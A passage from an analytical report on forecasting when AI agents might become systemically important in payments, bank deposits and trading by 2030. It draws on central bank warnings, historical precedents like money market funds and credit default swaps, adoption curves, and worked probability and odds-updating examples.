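The Committee's choice of adjective may prove more useful. It publishes its *Financial Stability Report* twice a year, so there should be eight more editions between 2027 and 2030. A forecaster could check whether "limited" had changed to "growing" and then to "material" four times as often as the UK's survey allows. However, the adjective is not tied to a number, and the Committee could change it because its members had revised their view of what counts as systemically important.

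Several of these bodies also share people and projects, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Andrew Bailey is governor of the Bank of England and chairs both its Financial Policy Committee and the FSB. The Bank contributed to the FSB's 12 practices and is a partner in the BIS's Project Logos. Similar warnings from the Committee, the FSB and the BIS therefore partly reflect one group's opinion. The Bundesbank's view is more independent, although the Bundesbank is also a partner in Logos.

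Barr and Breeden gave speeches, which officials often use to try out ideas that their colleagues don't yet share, while the Committee's report reflects what its members agreed to publish. A speech by Barr might be a good early sign of what the Federal Reserve will examine next, but a data request from the Fed to large banks would be much stronger evidence. Radmore reports in *BoE speaks on agentic AI* that Breeden called for scenario analysis, which would be a step towards a stress test.

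### Warnings about other kinds of AI

The Federal Reserve gave two different warnings about AI within one week in November. Barr's, on the 16th, was about agents. Three days later, Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026) reported a warning about AI companies' share prices in the minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates.

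News coverage of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report*, published on 26 November, described two different AI risks. That day, Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026) reported the Financial Policy Committee's concern that problems with energy, government debt and AI financing could hit at once. The next day, Business Quarter reported the Committee's concern about autonomous agents. A forecaster who read only the first article might have misclassified the warning, and one who read only the second might have thought agents were the Committee's main concern.

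Warnings about AI that summer were also easy to mistake for warnings about adoption. *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* (AJ Bell, 2026) covers a July warning from the Bank of England, which was about cyberattacks and high share prices. At the end of August, the FSB (2026) released Bailey's letter to G20 finance ministers, which warned about a disorderly fall in markets and about frontier AI. In October, *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) listed AI among the FSB's concerns beside volatile government bonds and private credit. Those other concerns are about prices and debt, which suggests that the concern about AI is too.

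In its November review, the ECB said that markets were vulnerable to disappointing news about the rate and form of AI adoption, because share prices depend on very ambitious earnings. The danger there is that businesses adopt AI too slowly, which is the opposite of the concern in warnings about agents, so the ECB's warning is not a sign of fast agent adoption. The special feature by Weistroffer is a better source of evidence on agents.

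These other risks could still affect adoption indirectly. A wave of AI-enabled attacks might lead banks to block more outside software, which would slow the adoption of agents. A collapse in AI share prices could leave AI companies with less money to offer agents cheaply, though their customers might keep using the ones they had. Firms in the UK survey worry about AI-enabled attacks much more than regulators' speeches on agents would suggest. They rated the amplification of cyber risk as the most serious systemic concern from widespread AI. According to DIGIT, 57% thought the risk of attackers exploiting AI-related cyber threats at scale was already high or severe, and 80% expected it to be within one to three years. This industry forecast has a time frame, but it covers cyber risk rather than the adoption of agents.

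Forecasters can overestimate the use of AI agents if they treat every official warning about AI as a warning about agents. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% chance that agents will control a tenth of some large bank's uninsured deposits by the end of 2030, and multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each warning. Between June and November 2026 the forecaster reads five headlines: one from PYMNTS on the FSB's June consultation, one from AJ Bell in July, and one each from Central Banking, Financial News and Business Quarter in November. The PYMNTS headline included "agentic AI risk", although the 12 practices in the consultation cover all AI. Five updates would raise the forecast to 46%. Only the Business Quarter article was mainly about agents that can act on their own, and counting that one alone would give 14%.

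## How long earlier financial technologies took to become systemic

One way to choose a starting figure, like the 10% in that example, is to look up a base rate, which is how often, or how fast, something happened in comparable past cases. Agents have several plausible comparisons, and their base rates differ widely. If agents are like consumer apps, they might spread in three or four years, as chatbots did. If they are more like a new way to look after savings, they might follow money market funds, which existed for 36 years before their first major run.

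This section compares earlier financial technologies by four dates: when each launched, when a substantial total could first be measured, when officials first warned about it, and when the first stress event occurred. The time from launch to scale is relevant to whether agents will initiate €10bn of retail payments a day. The dates of the first warning and stress event are relevant to the questions about the Financial Policy Committee and about a crisis.

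### Money market funds

A money market fund pools savers' cash, lends it for short periods to governments, banks and companies, and lets savers withdraw at any time at a fixed price, usually $1 a share. In the 1970s, US law capped the interest that banks could pay on deposits, and market rates rose above the cap. Savers moved their money into these funds to earn more interest, as an AI agent managing their savings would, which makes the funds the closest precedent for deposits managed by agents.

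Federal Reserve History's *Money Market Mutual Funds* (2025) reports that the first money market fund opened in 1972, and that there were 36 by 1975 and 90 by 1980. Volcker (1981), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told a House subcommittee in June that the funds' assets had doubled since the previous year, from $60bn to $120bn.

That growth depended on the gap between market rates and bank rates. The funds' total assets fell in 1983 and again in 1985, after interest rates had come down and deregulation had let banks compete (Los Angeles Times, 1989). Agents that move savings to higher rates would face the same cycle. When the gap is only half a percentage point, the saver with £30,000 gains just £150 a year by switching, so the number of people who delegate could rise quickly in a year of high rates and fall afterwards.

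Officials noticed the weakness of money market funds early. In 1977 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued its first rule for them, which tried to limit the accounting that kept the share price at $1. The industry resisted, and the SEC granted exemptions before switching to a different rule in 1983. A 1978 textbook by Marcia Stigum described how a run would go. Rates would rise, many investors would redeem at once, and the fund would sell assets at a loss and run out of money before everyone was paid. Volcker told Congress he was concerned about "more and more short-term liabilities subject to rapid shifting". But most of his testimony was about fair competition and control of the money supply, and he thought the funds had not added to pressure on banks as a whole.

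Money market funds had few serious problems for decades. One fund lost money in 1980, about a dozen did in 1989 and 1990, and about a dozen more did in 1994. The companies behind the funds covered every loss except one, in 1994, when a small fund failed without starting a wider run. Then in September 2008 the Reserve Primary Fund, which had opened in 1972, lost money on Lehman Brothers debt, and investors withdrew more than $400bn from funds of its type.

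The rescues protected investors but kept them from learning that they could lose money. AI companies could have a similar effect if they quietly refunded customers for their agents' mistakes. Few losses would appear on record while agents controlled more and more money.

### Credit default swaps

A credit default swap works like insurance on a debt. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. Unlike with ordinary insurance, the buyer does not have to own the debt. *The reform of European credit default swap market* dates the product to 1991, while Euromoney traces it to New York in 1992.

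A British Bankers' Association survey in July 2000 put all credit derivatives at about $600bn, more than three times the 1997 figure, according to the Bank of England's *Recent Developments in Financial Markets* (2001). Credit default swaps alone then grew from $632bn in mid-2001 to $8.4trn in late 2004 and more than $62trn at the end of 2007, doubling about once a year. A forecaster in 2000 who assumed that the market would keep tripling every three years would have expected about $9trn by the end of 2007, but the actual figure was almost seven times as high.

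These totals exaggerate the money at risk because they add up the maximum payout on every contract, including the many that dealers make with each other. *Credit Default Swaps and the Credit Crisis* (Stulz, 2009) gives the example of Ford Motor Company, which had $36bn of contracts written on it in May 2009, while the debt of its car business was $25.8bn at the end of 2008. Like the unfiltered count of x402 payments, the total showed rapid growth without showing who would lose how much.

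The Bank of England raised concerns about credit derivatives about seven years before the 2008 financial crisis. In March 2001 David Clementi, a deputy governor, said that a market for credit risk could make the system safer but raised questions about its transparency and documentation. That December the Bank warned that credit derivatives might merely shift concentrations of risk. Hughes (2001), in *Shifting credit risk poses regulation problem, says Bank*, noted that the institutions taking on the risk were usually insurers and investment funds. In 2008 the US government had to rescue AIG, an insurer that had sold large amounts of protection through credit derivatives.

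Some officials were worried, but in 2004 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said that credit derivatives and other complex instruments had helped make the financial system more resilient. A forecaster who relied on the most senior official would have lowered their estimate of the odds of a crisis four years before the 2008 crisis.

Economists still disagree about how much credit default swaps were to blame for the financial crisis. Stulz concludes that they did not cause its dramatic events and that the swap market worked well for much of the crisis's first year. But he also says that investors wanted more exposure to risky US mortgages than the existing mortgages could supply, and used swaps to create the rest. Early warnings about swaps mainly concerned a different use, in which banks passed on the risk of their loans. AI agents might likewise cause damage through a use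 that hardly exists yet.

### The lags compared

Online and phone banking is a third, partial case. In February 2018, the Basel Committee, which sets global standards for banks, noted in the BIS's *Implications of fintech developments for banks and bank supervisors* that new technology let customers "automatically change between different savings accounts". This could make deposits more volatile and leave banks short of cash. The committee was describing a savings agent more than eight years before Barr's speech in Milan. In the stress event that followed, the 2023 bank run, depositors still moved their money themselves.

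| Technology | Launch | Measurable scale | First official warning | First stress event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money market funds | 1972 | 1981: $120bn of assets | 1981: Volcker on rapidly shifting liabilities | 2008: run of more than $400bn |
| Credit default swaps | 1991 | 2000: about $600bn for all credit derivatives | 2001: Clementi on transparency | 2008: rescue of AIG, with the swaps' role in dispute |
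| Online and phone banking | Gradual | No single measure | 2018: Basel Committee on automatic switching | 2023: run on Silicon Valley Bank |

The next table gives the lags in years.

| Lag | Money market funds | Credit default swaps | Online and phone banking | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch to scale | 9 | 9 | – | 9 | 9 |
| Launch to warning | 9 | 10 | – | 9.5 | 9–10 |
| Launch to stress | 36 | 17 | – | 26.5 | 17–36 |
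| Warning to stress | 27 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5–27 |

A median of two or three cases is a weak base rate, and some of the agreement between cases comes from the method. Officials tend to start measuring a market's size when they start to worry about it, so the figure for scale and the warning often come from the same speech. The two totals also measure different things, since $120bn was actual savings and $600bn was a sum of maximum payouts. If the 1977 accounting rule counts as the first warning about money market funds, the lag from launch to warning falls to five years and the lag from warning to stress rises to 31 years.

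The lags from launch to stress have a worse problem, because both 2008 dates reflect the failure of Lehman Brothers. If a similar crisis had come in 1998, the lags would have been 26 years and 7 years, with no change in either technology. These lags mostly measure how long it took for a severe enough shock to occur. The lag from launch to scale is a better measure of adoption. A nine-year lag from 2025, when x402 appeared, gives 2034, but choosing an earlier or later launch date would shift that estimate by the same number of years.

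Algorithmic trading, stablecoins, Pix, UPI and Yu'e Bao (a money market fund sold through Alipay) would be useful additions to the table. Their dates should come from documents written at the time, because people looking back from a crisis tend to remember the warning just before it and forget the ones from ten years earlier.

### What the warnings were worth

In all three cases, officials gave a warning before the stress event. Two of the events came five to ten years after their warnings, and one of these, the 2023 run, came after five years and a month. The third, the run that Volcker warned about in his testimony, came more than 25 years later.

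That three-out-of-three record is much less impressive than it looks, because the table includes only cases where something went wrong and so leaves out warnings that led nowhere. The Basel Committee's 2018 report lists 13 kinds of risk from financial technology, four for consumers and nine for banks, and deposit volatility is the last of the nine. With that many risks listed, the report had a good chance of including the next one to cause trouble.

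It is also hard to establish that a financial technology had no systemic effect. In 2007, after 26 years without a run, a fair-minded historian would have listed money market funds as a false alarm, but they suffered a run in 2008. A warning that has not yet come true looks the same as one that never will, so it is better to count the years in which the predicted event could have happened.

Stress followed official warnings after 27, 7 and 5 years in the three cases. That is three events in 39 years, or about 7.7% a year, which implies a 33% chance of stress within five years of a warning. Suppose officials also warned about five other technologies, none of which had caused stress ten years later, and those warnings were forgotten. Including them gives three events in 89 years, or 3.4% a year, and a 16% chance within five years. The true number of forgotten warnings is probably higher than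 five.

Official action is also a poor sign of danger because regulators can act for unrelated reasons. In March 1980 the Federal Reserve ordered money market funds to deposit with it 15% of any growth in their assets, at no interest, and it lifted the order that July. A question about whether the central bank would impose a binding rule on the funds would have resolved yes, but the order was part of a programme against inflation and had nothing to do with runs. A year later the Fed's chairman, Paul Volcker, asked Congress for permanent reserve requirements on the funds that people used like current accounts, and Congress declined.

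### Technologies that stalled

Peer-to-peer lending, in which savers lend directly to borrowers through a website, has survived without replacing banks, though it once seemed that it might. The Basel Committee's 2018 report found that it had a small market share in most countries. The platforms had trouble matching lenders with borrowers, and they increasingly raised money from banks, pension funds and insurers instead of small savers.

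Agents could follow the same path if company treasurers and banks adopted them but consumers did not. A forecaster who tracked only consumer use would then wrongly conclude that agents had failed to spread.

The same report judged that cryptocurrencies had failed to spread as a means of payment because their prices were unstable, their users were anonymous and large volumes were difficult to handle. A fair sample would also include robo-advisers, which choose investments for customers by following fixed rules, and the chatbots that banks put on their websites. Building one means picking a past year, listing every financial technology that people then called important, and following all of them to the present.

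### Why early growth cannot show the ceiling

A technology that will stall and one that will take over can look identical for years. Economists have described the spread of new technology with an S-shaped curve since Zvi Griliches used one in 1957 for the share of US corn land planted with hybrid seed. Growth is slow at first, then fast, and then slow again as the remaining potential users run out. The usual version is the logistic curve:

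y(t) = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here *y(t)* is the level of use at time *t*, and *L* is the ceiling. The early doubling time is about 0.69 ÷ *k*, where *k* is the growth rate. Use reaches half the ceiling at the midpoint *t₀*, when growth starts to slow.

In one possible future, the share of a bank's uninsured deposits that agents control has a ceiling of 5%, with *k* at 1.03 and the midpoint after 4.46 years. In another, the ceiling is 50%, with *k* at 1 and the midpoint after 6.91 years.

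| Years from the start | Ceiling of 5% | Ceiling of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| 2 | 0.37% | 0.37% |
| 3 | 0.91% | 0.99% |
| 4 | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 4.1% | 14.4% |
| 8 | 4.9% | 37% |
| 12 | 5.0% | 49.7% |

The two curves agree to the second decimal place for two years, but their final values differ by a factor of ten. Only the second passes 10%, after about five and a half years. The gap in the third year, 0.91% against 0.99%, would be too small to detect in practice, given that Hodge's two estimates of how much x402 money came from agents differ more than twelvefold.

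Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why measuring early adoption more carefully would not show where it will level off. Early data contain a lot of information about what makes a technology grow but almost none about what will stop it. The paper constructs curves that grow at exactly the same rate until they reach half of their ceilings, so even perfect data from before that point could not tell them apart. The problem also arises in practice, because the first users of a technology often differ from later ones. We can learn almost nothing about how finance chiefs will handle $20m from hobbyists who let software spend a few cents on x402.

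Sandberg and colleagues find that fitted curves also tend to place the slowdown too close to the date of the forecast. They cite decades of predictions that world oil production was about to peak, while production kept rising. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, reports that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as the data allow, and that noisier data make this worse. A forecaster who fits a curve to the first years of agent payments should therefore expect the estimated ceiling to be too low, as well as very uncertain.

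An S-curve may be the wrong shape for the amount of money agents control. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, cites earlier research showing that the logistic curve suits the share of people who have adopted a technology but fits badly when it must also reflect how much each of them uses it. The number of people with agents could follow an S-curve while the money under agents' control jumped whenever a few large companies adopted them. Money market funds had two years of shrinking assets in the middle of their rise, which no S-curve allows.

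Forecasters have to estimate the ceiling on adoption from evidence other than the adoption curve. The FCA has surveyed UK consumers about their willingness to delegate, but nothing similar exists for company treasurers.

### Whether adoption is getting faster

New technologies seem to spread faster than old ones. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated that countries adopted 15 technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. Fink and colleagues extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. Their average was 51 years for the telephone, 14 for the personal computer, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. The lag was about 1.1% shorter for each year later that a technology was invented, or 0.7% shorter in rich countries.

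These lags measure the time until a technology arrived in a country, not the time until most people used it. The average covers both rich and poor countries.

The recent figures also exaggerate the trend toward shorter lags. Fink and colleagues' data end in 2023, so a technology from 2009 could not show a lag of more than 14 years, however slowly it spread. The only inventions after 1990 in their sample are three generations of mobile network, whose adoption they measure by the number of people living within reach of a signal. By that measure, a savings agent would count as adopted everywhere on the day it went on sale. Their summary gives an average lag of 15 years for technologies since 2000, but the two from that period in their table, 3G and 4G, have lags of 7 and 2 years.

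Technologies that needed new equipment and new habits have spread slowly even in recent decades. Solar power took an average of 56 years from the first silicon cell in 1954, and electric cars took 37 from a 1973 prototype. These figures depend heavily on the starting date, and few people would now say that the electric car was launched in 1973.

### How fast people and firms took up generative AI

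The best evidence on speed comes from generative AI, the technology that agents are built on. An early survey by David Deming and colleagues found that 39.4% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using it within two years of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported that the internet took two years to reach 20% adoption and the personal computer took three.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming) shows adoption rising from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 54.5% a year later and 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. The rise of nearly four points in that last quarter was as large as any in the series, so adoption has not visibly started to slow. The Pew Research Center (2026) asked all adults about ChatGPT alone and found that use rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025 and 44% in February 2026, though it changed the question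 in the last round.

AI use is widespread but fairly light. About a quarter of users say they use the tools every day, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that the share of workers using AI is at least a fifth in more than 80% of occupations, but at least half in only 40% of occupations and less than 3% of tasks. The Pew Research Center found that 66% of Americans under 30 have used a chatbot, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. The UK survey found the same pattern by age.

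Firms have been slower than people to adopt AI. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of US businesses were using AI from December 2025 to May 2026. In finance and insurance the figure was 33.9% in early May, with no significant change since December. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds that weighting firms by number of employees raises the national figure from 18% to 32%, because large firms are more likely to use AI.

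Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculates that the share of firms using AI rose by 68% in the year to September 2025. The Census Bureau then widened its question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function, so the figures from before and after the change can't be joined into one series. Growth appears to slow at the same point that the question changed.

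Firms have forecast their own short-term AI use fairly accurately. A Federal Reserve note (2026) reports that about 9% of US firms expected at the start of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and that the actual share had reached that level by the end of June. Around the turn of 2026, firms expected the share to reach 22% within six months, but it was 19.8% in early May. The Bank of England and FCA found that no more than 9% of British financial firms expect agents to do sensitive tasks by October 2027. If these firms are about as accurate as US firms, that figure is a decent short-range forecast and is more likely to be slightly too high than much too low.

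Firms expect surprisingly little growth in AI use over the next three years. Senior executives in seven countries told researchers between May and July 2026 that, on balance, only 4% of firms would go from using no AI to using some. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that firms in most of those countries even forecast a fall in their use of generative AI, but it does not explain why. Executives' three-year forecasts can be wrong far more easily than their six-month forecasts, and few of them would have predicted the past three years.

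### What could make agents faster or slower

Unlike most of these technologies, agents don't require a new network or device, because they work through existing bank accounts, cards and instant payment systems. Nearly two-thirds of working-age Americans already use generative AI, so a supplier could give a product that its customers use every week the ability to make payments. Chatbots spread the same way, and their adoption is the best argument for a lag much shorter than nine years.

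But people could try a chatbot for free and forget about it. Giving an AI agent control of an account risks losing money to its mistakes, and the rules on who bears the loss are still unsettled. The UK survey already shows a gap between trying AI and trusting it with an account.

Banks also have more power over agents than they had over money market funds. Officials at small banks complained in the 1970s that they could not compete, but customers could leave simply by writing a cheque to a fund. In 1979 the Justice Department declined to treat cheque-writing on a fund as illegal deposit-taking, and the Federal Reserve preferred letting banks pay depositors more to imposing controls on the funds. A savings agent, however, has to go through the customer's bank, which can block it. Company treasurers face less of this resistance, so if nine years is a reasonable guess for consumers, the lag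 for company money could be much shorter.

In the 1980s, banks also raised the rates they paid savers once deregulation allowed it. Money market funds lost some of their appeal, and their assets shrank for a time. A bank that feared agents today could likewise pay every saver close to the market rate. That would be expensive, but savers would have much less reason to set up an agent. Adoption figures would then look reassuringly low, though savers' trust in agents would have little to do with the low numbers.

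## Building the forecast and revising it

Suppose a supervisor wants to know the chance that AI agents will matter to the financial system by the end of 2030. The forecaster chooses a threshold, estimates today's level as a range, counts how many times that level must double to reach the threshold, and sets a range of doubling times. The forecaster then checks the result against ceilings and past cases, allows for barriers, and combines the routes by which agents could become important. Payments are the best place to learn the procedure because they leave records, while deposits need a different calculation.

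### Counting the doublings

One possible threshold is 1% of payments through the main UK systems, or about £4bn a day. The wording has to specify whether CHAPS is included, because the Bank of England counts it in its total for "recognised" payment systems even though it is not formally one of them. Without CHAPS, 1% would be about £0.5bn a day, three doublings lower.

The narrowest estimate of today's level is Hodge's $5,000–11,000 a month of x402 payments that pass the strict test for agents. The threshold is about £120bn a month, or $160bn at roughly $1.30 to the pound. If *S* is today's level, *T* is the threshold and *d* is the doubling time, then

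number of doublings = log₂( *T* ÷ *S* )

waiting time = *d* × log₂( *T* ÷ *S* ).

The threshold is about 15 million times the starting figure of $11,000, so payments must double 24 times to reach it. That would take six years if they double every three months and twelve years if they double every six. Hodge's looser test raises the starting figure to about $120,000 a month, which leaves about 20 doublings.

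Both figures exclude payments made outside public blockchains, which could total far more. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), a scorecard from an annual review of the industry, cites the founder of the company Instinct, who reported roughly $1bn of transactions a year. People may have approved many of those purchases one by one, so this figure appears in the table only as a high guess at the total of the excluded payments.

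| Today's level | Value per month | Doublings needed | If one takes 3 months | If one takes 6 months | If one takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x402, strict test | $11,000 | 24 | End of 2032 | End of 2038 | 2050 |
| x402, looser test | $120,000 | 20 | End of 2031 | End of 2036 | 2046 |
| x402 on Base after Artemis's filter, scripts included | $2m | 16 | End of 2030 | End of 2034 | 2042 |
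| Instinct, if every transaction counted | $83m | 11 | Autumn 2029 | Mid-2032 | 2037 |

The forecast is less sensitive to an error in today's level than to an error in the doubling time. If today's level is wrong by a factor of ten, the number of doublings needed changes by 3.3, which is ten months at the fastest pace in the table. Getting the doubling time wrong by a factor of two makes the whole wait wrong by a factor of two.

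A question that uses a yearly average, like the earlier one about €10bn of euro retail payments a day, resolves yes slightly later. When payments double every three months, the average for the year is about a third of the level at the end of December.

### Choosing a doubling time

The record of agent payments is too short and erratic to estimate a growth rate from. According to Hodge, the number of agents paying through x402 rose in spring 2026, peaked mid-year and then fell back, while the value they moved stayed small.

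Wider counts can support very different forecasts depending on the starting month. GOAT Network (2026), a blockchain company, reports that x402 payments peaked near 731,000 a day in December 2025 and fell to roughly 57,000 a day by February. In the 30 days to late May, Base alone handled 3.1 million, or about 103,000 a day. A trend line from February to May shows payments doubling every four months, while one from December to May shows them halving every two months. Other analysts date the peak to November and put it several times higher, which would change both rates.

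Earlier technologies are a better guide. Credit default swaps doubled about once a year for more than six years. India's UPI is close to a best case for growth in a payment system. Its monthly value rose from about ₹7bn in December 2016 to about ₹1trn in December 2018, which is seven doublings, or one every three and a half months. The Indian government helped by withdrawing most banknotes in November 2016. The next five doublings took about seven years.

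UPI also started that run from a much higher level. In December 2016 it handled roughly $100m, about 13 doublings above Hodge's strict figure for agents. It then took about six years to reach $160bn a month. If agent payments jumped to $100m a month tomorrow and then grew as UPI did, they would reach the UK threshold in about 2033.

The jump to $100m is plausible. A million people who each let an agent spend £100 a month would be enough, and one popular app could sign them up within a year. Later doublings are harder, because each one needs as much new money as all the earlier ones put together. An average doubling time of 3 to 12 months is reasonable, but three months looks optimistic after the first dozen or so doublings.

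### Ceilings and barriers

A growth calculation can run past what is physically or commercially possible, so the forecaster has to check what reaching the threshold would require. The x402 payments that Hodge counted averaged about 26 cents. At that size, £4bn a day would take about 20 billion payments a day, more than thirty times as many as UPI handles. The average payment would therefore have to become far larger, and tracking only the number of transactions won't show whether that has begun.

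Shoppers' agents alone could not reach the threshold either. UK households spend roughly £5bn a day on everything, including rent. If the 20% of adults who told the FCA's survey they would use AI that acts on its own let it handle a third of their spending, agents would pay out about £0.3bn a day. That is a twelfth of the threshold, and company payments would have to supply the rest. If CHAPS is left out, the threshold is £0.5bn, and shoppers' agents would make up most of that.

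A barrier can change the forecast by delaying adoption or by lowering the level it eventually reaches. A missing standard usually causes a delay. Andrew Shikiar, who runs the FIDO Alliance, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that nobody can reliably confirm who is behind a payment that an agent starts. His organisation develops standards for this, so he has an interest in saying so, but banks report the same problem. If fixing it took until the end of 2028, and growth started only then, every date in the table would be two years later.

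The IMF's *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (2026) describes a harder barrier, which is that AI behaves probabilistically while authorisation rules must give the same answer every time. Supervisors might resolve this by capping what an agent can pay without approval. A low cap would permanently limit the total that agents pay, however many people used them.

Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. That share could rise as people get used to agents, or fall after a widely reported fraud.

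The growth path therefore has a low probability. To reach the threshold by the end of 2030, agent payments would have to double every two months from Hodge's strict figure, every two and a half months from the looser one, or every four and a half months from Instinct's. If the forecaster gives these starting points weights of 60%, 25% and 15%, and chances of 0.5%, 1% and 10% of reaching the threshold in time, the weighted total is about 2%. About three-quarters of that total comes from the Instinct case, in which agent payments are already far larger than the public record suggests.

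But payments could also reach the threshold in one step. A large bank sending £40bn a day through CHAPS, for example, would meet the UK threshold by itself if it let an agent release a tenth of that money without anyone's approval. Few firms in the UK regulators' survey expected to give agents such sensitive tasks by October 2027, and a bank would want a long trial first. Even so, AI could change a lot in four years, and 8% seems a fair guess for this path. Together the two paths give payments about a 10% chance of reaching the threshold by the end of 2030.

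### Why deposits need another method

For deposits, the forecast event is agents controlling a tenth of the uninsured deposits at some large bank by the end of 2030. At a bank with £40bn in uninsured deposits, two hundred company treasurers who each gave an agent authority over £20m would be enough. Their agents might pay out nothing for a year, because the money is already where the treasurers want it, and then send out all £4bn in one evening. In that case, data on agent payments would not show the agents' control of the deposits until the money left.

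Counting doublings also assumes steady growth from many small decisions. If a treasury software supplier added an automatic setting for moving cash, a bank's share could rise from almost nothing to a tenth within months.

The forecast works better as a chain of conditions. Suppose the forecaster gives a 70% chance that suppliers sell agents with standing authority over company cash by the end of 2028. If they do, there is a 50% chance that large banks accept payments from those agents without a person's approval. If both happen, there is a 30% chance that enough treasurers at one bank switch the agents on by the end of 2030. The product is 10.5%, or about 10%.

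A forecaster has to estimate the probability of each step assuming that the earlier steps have already happened. If good products are on sale and many companies want them, banks have more reason to accept them, so a forecaster who judges the banks' step on its own will probably set its probability too low. Long chains of steps also make the outcome look less likely than it is. Six steps that each look likely, at 70%, have a combined probability of only 12%.

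The event also occurs if any large bank crosses the threshold, so it takes only one unusually bold bank. If thirty banks each had an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one crossed would be 26%. Their chances are not independent, because banks use the same suppliers and face similar rules, so the true figure would be lower. As a check, the nine-year lag from launch to scale in past cases suggests a date of about 2034, which is consistent with a small but not negligible chance by 2030.

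### Combining the routes

For the third route, trading, suppose the forecaster puts a 20% chance on delegated agents placing a tenth of US retail investors' share orders, by value, before the end of 2030. This is higher than the chances for the other two routes because some brokers already let customers' agents trade. All three figures are illustrative. The supervisor wants the chance that at least one of the three events happens.

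The answer depends on how far the routes overlap. If payments and deposits could reach their thresholds only in futures where trading had also reached its own, the chance of at least one would be 20%. If the three were independent, it would be

1 − (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 35%.

Adding the three probabilities gives 40%, which would be right only if no two of the events could happen together. That is hard to believe, because better models would make all three more likely.

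One way to choose a figure between 20% and 35% is to look for a cause the events share. Suppose there is a 25% chance that banks, AI suppliers and regulators agree by 2028 on who pays for an agent's mistakes. Suppose also that agreement would raise the chance for trading to 65% and the chances for payments and deposits to 37% each, and that without it they would be 5%, 1% and 1%. The overall chances are still 20%, 10% and 10%, but the chance of at least one event is about 27%.

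The example also shows that the most useful news would be whether liability is settled. On these assumptions, settling it would raise the combined forecast from 27% to 86%, and failing to settle it would cut the forecast to 7%. Real effects would be smaller, since settling liability alone would not make treasurers trust the software.

### Revising the forecast

The odds method used earlier to compare countries A and B also works for the three routes. The 20% forecast for trading is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose a US regulator blames an unusual move in a share price on retail investors' agents, and the forecaster thinks such a finding is three times as likely if agents are on course for a tenth of retail orders than if they are not. The odds become 3 to 4, or 43%. If the three routes are independent, the combined forecast rises from 35% to 54%.

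The forecast should also fall when an expected sign fails to appear. Suppose the forecaster gave the regulator's finding a 60% chance of appearing by the end of 2028 if the event was coming and a 20% chance if it was not. If no finding appears by then, the odds of the event halve, and a forecast of 20% drops to 11%. Forecasters who update only on news drift upwards because news outlets rarely report that something did not happen.

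Several signs can also come from one cause. After the regulator's finding, an exchange might tighten its rules for agents and an official might give a speech about the case. The rule and the speech mostly repeat what the finding already showed, so if the finding multiplies the odds by three, multiplying by 1.2 for each of the other two would be closer, which gives a forecast of about 52%. Multiplying by three for all three signs would give 87%.

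The table lists signs to watch and a rough weight for each. The weight is the number to multiply the odds of the named route by.

| Sign | Source | Frequency | Route | Rough weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing permissions for software to pay from business accounts triple in a year | Banks, if a supervisor asks them | Not yet collected | Deposits | 4 |
| A regulator makes banks report how much money agents could withdraw | Supervisors' notices | Irregular | Deposits | 3 |
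| A large US bank lets customers' own agents make payments | Bank announcements | Irregular | Deposits | 2 |
| More than a quarter of firms use agents for sensitive tasks | Bank of England and FCA survey | Every two years | Payments, deposits | 3 |
| A card network reports over $1bn a month paid under standing permission | Earnings calls of Visa and Mastercard | Quarterly | Payments | 3 |
| Visa or Mastercard sets a rule on liability for agents' purchases | Card network rules | Irregular | Payments | 1.5 |
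| Payments bunch at new times of day | Central banks' settlement records | Daily, though seldom public | Payments | 1.2 |
| x402 payments that pass the strict test exceed $1m a month | Blockchain analysts | Irregular | Payments | 1.2 |
| A regulator or exchange blames a share price move on retail agents | Regulators' and exchanges' notices | Irregular | Trading | 3 |
| The Financial Policy Committee stops calling agents' role "limited" | *Financial Stability Report* | Twice a year | All | 2 |
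| Instant payments grow by a third | Payment system operators | Monthly or quarterly | Deposits | 1.05 |

Nobody collects data on the most useful sign, and the monthly figures are among the least useful. The sign about payments at new times of day is based on the prediction in the IMF's note that agents will change banks' cash needs within the day by choosing better moments to pay. It gets a low weight because new payment rules or longer opening hours could have the same effect.

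Forecasters should write down how much weight to give each sign before the news arrives, because people tend to choose a bigger number after a dramatic headline. Reviewing the forecast on fixed dates also helps. Doing so whenever a *Financial Stability Report* is published would be convenient, and it would make forecasters count the signs that had not appeared.

The forecast should also fall as time passes without the event. If the 20% chance were spread evenly over the four years to the end of 2030, two years without the event would lower it to about 11%. Gradual growth in the use of agents is more likely to reach the threshold late in the period, so the drop should be smaller if growth is on track.

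### Published forecasts and their record

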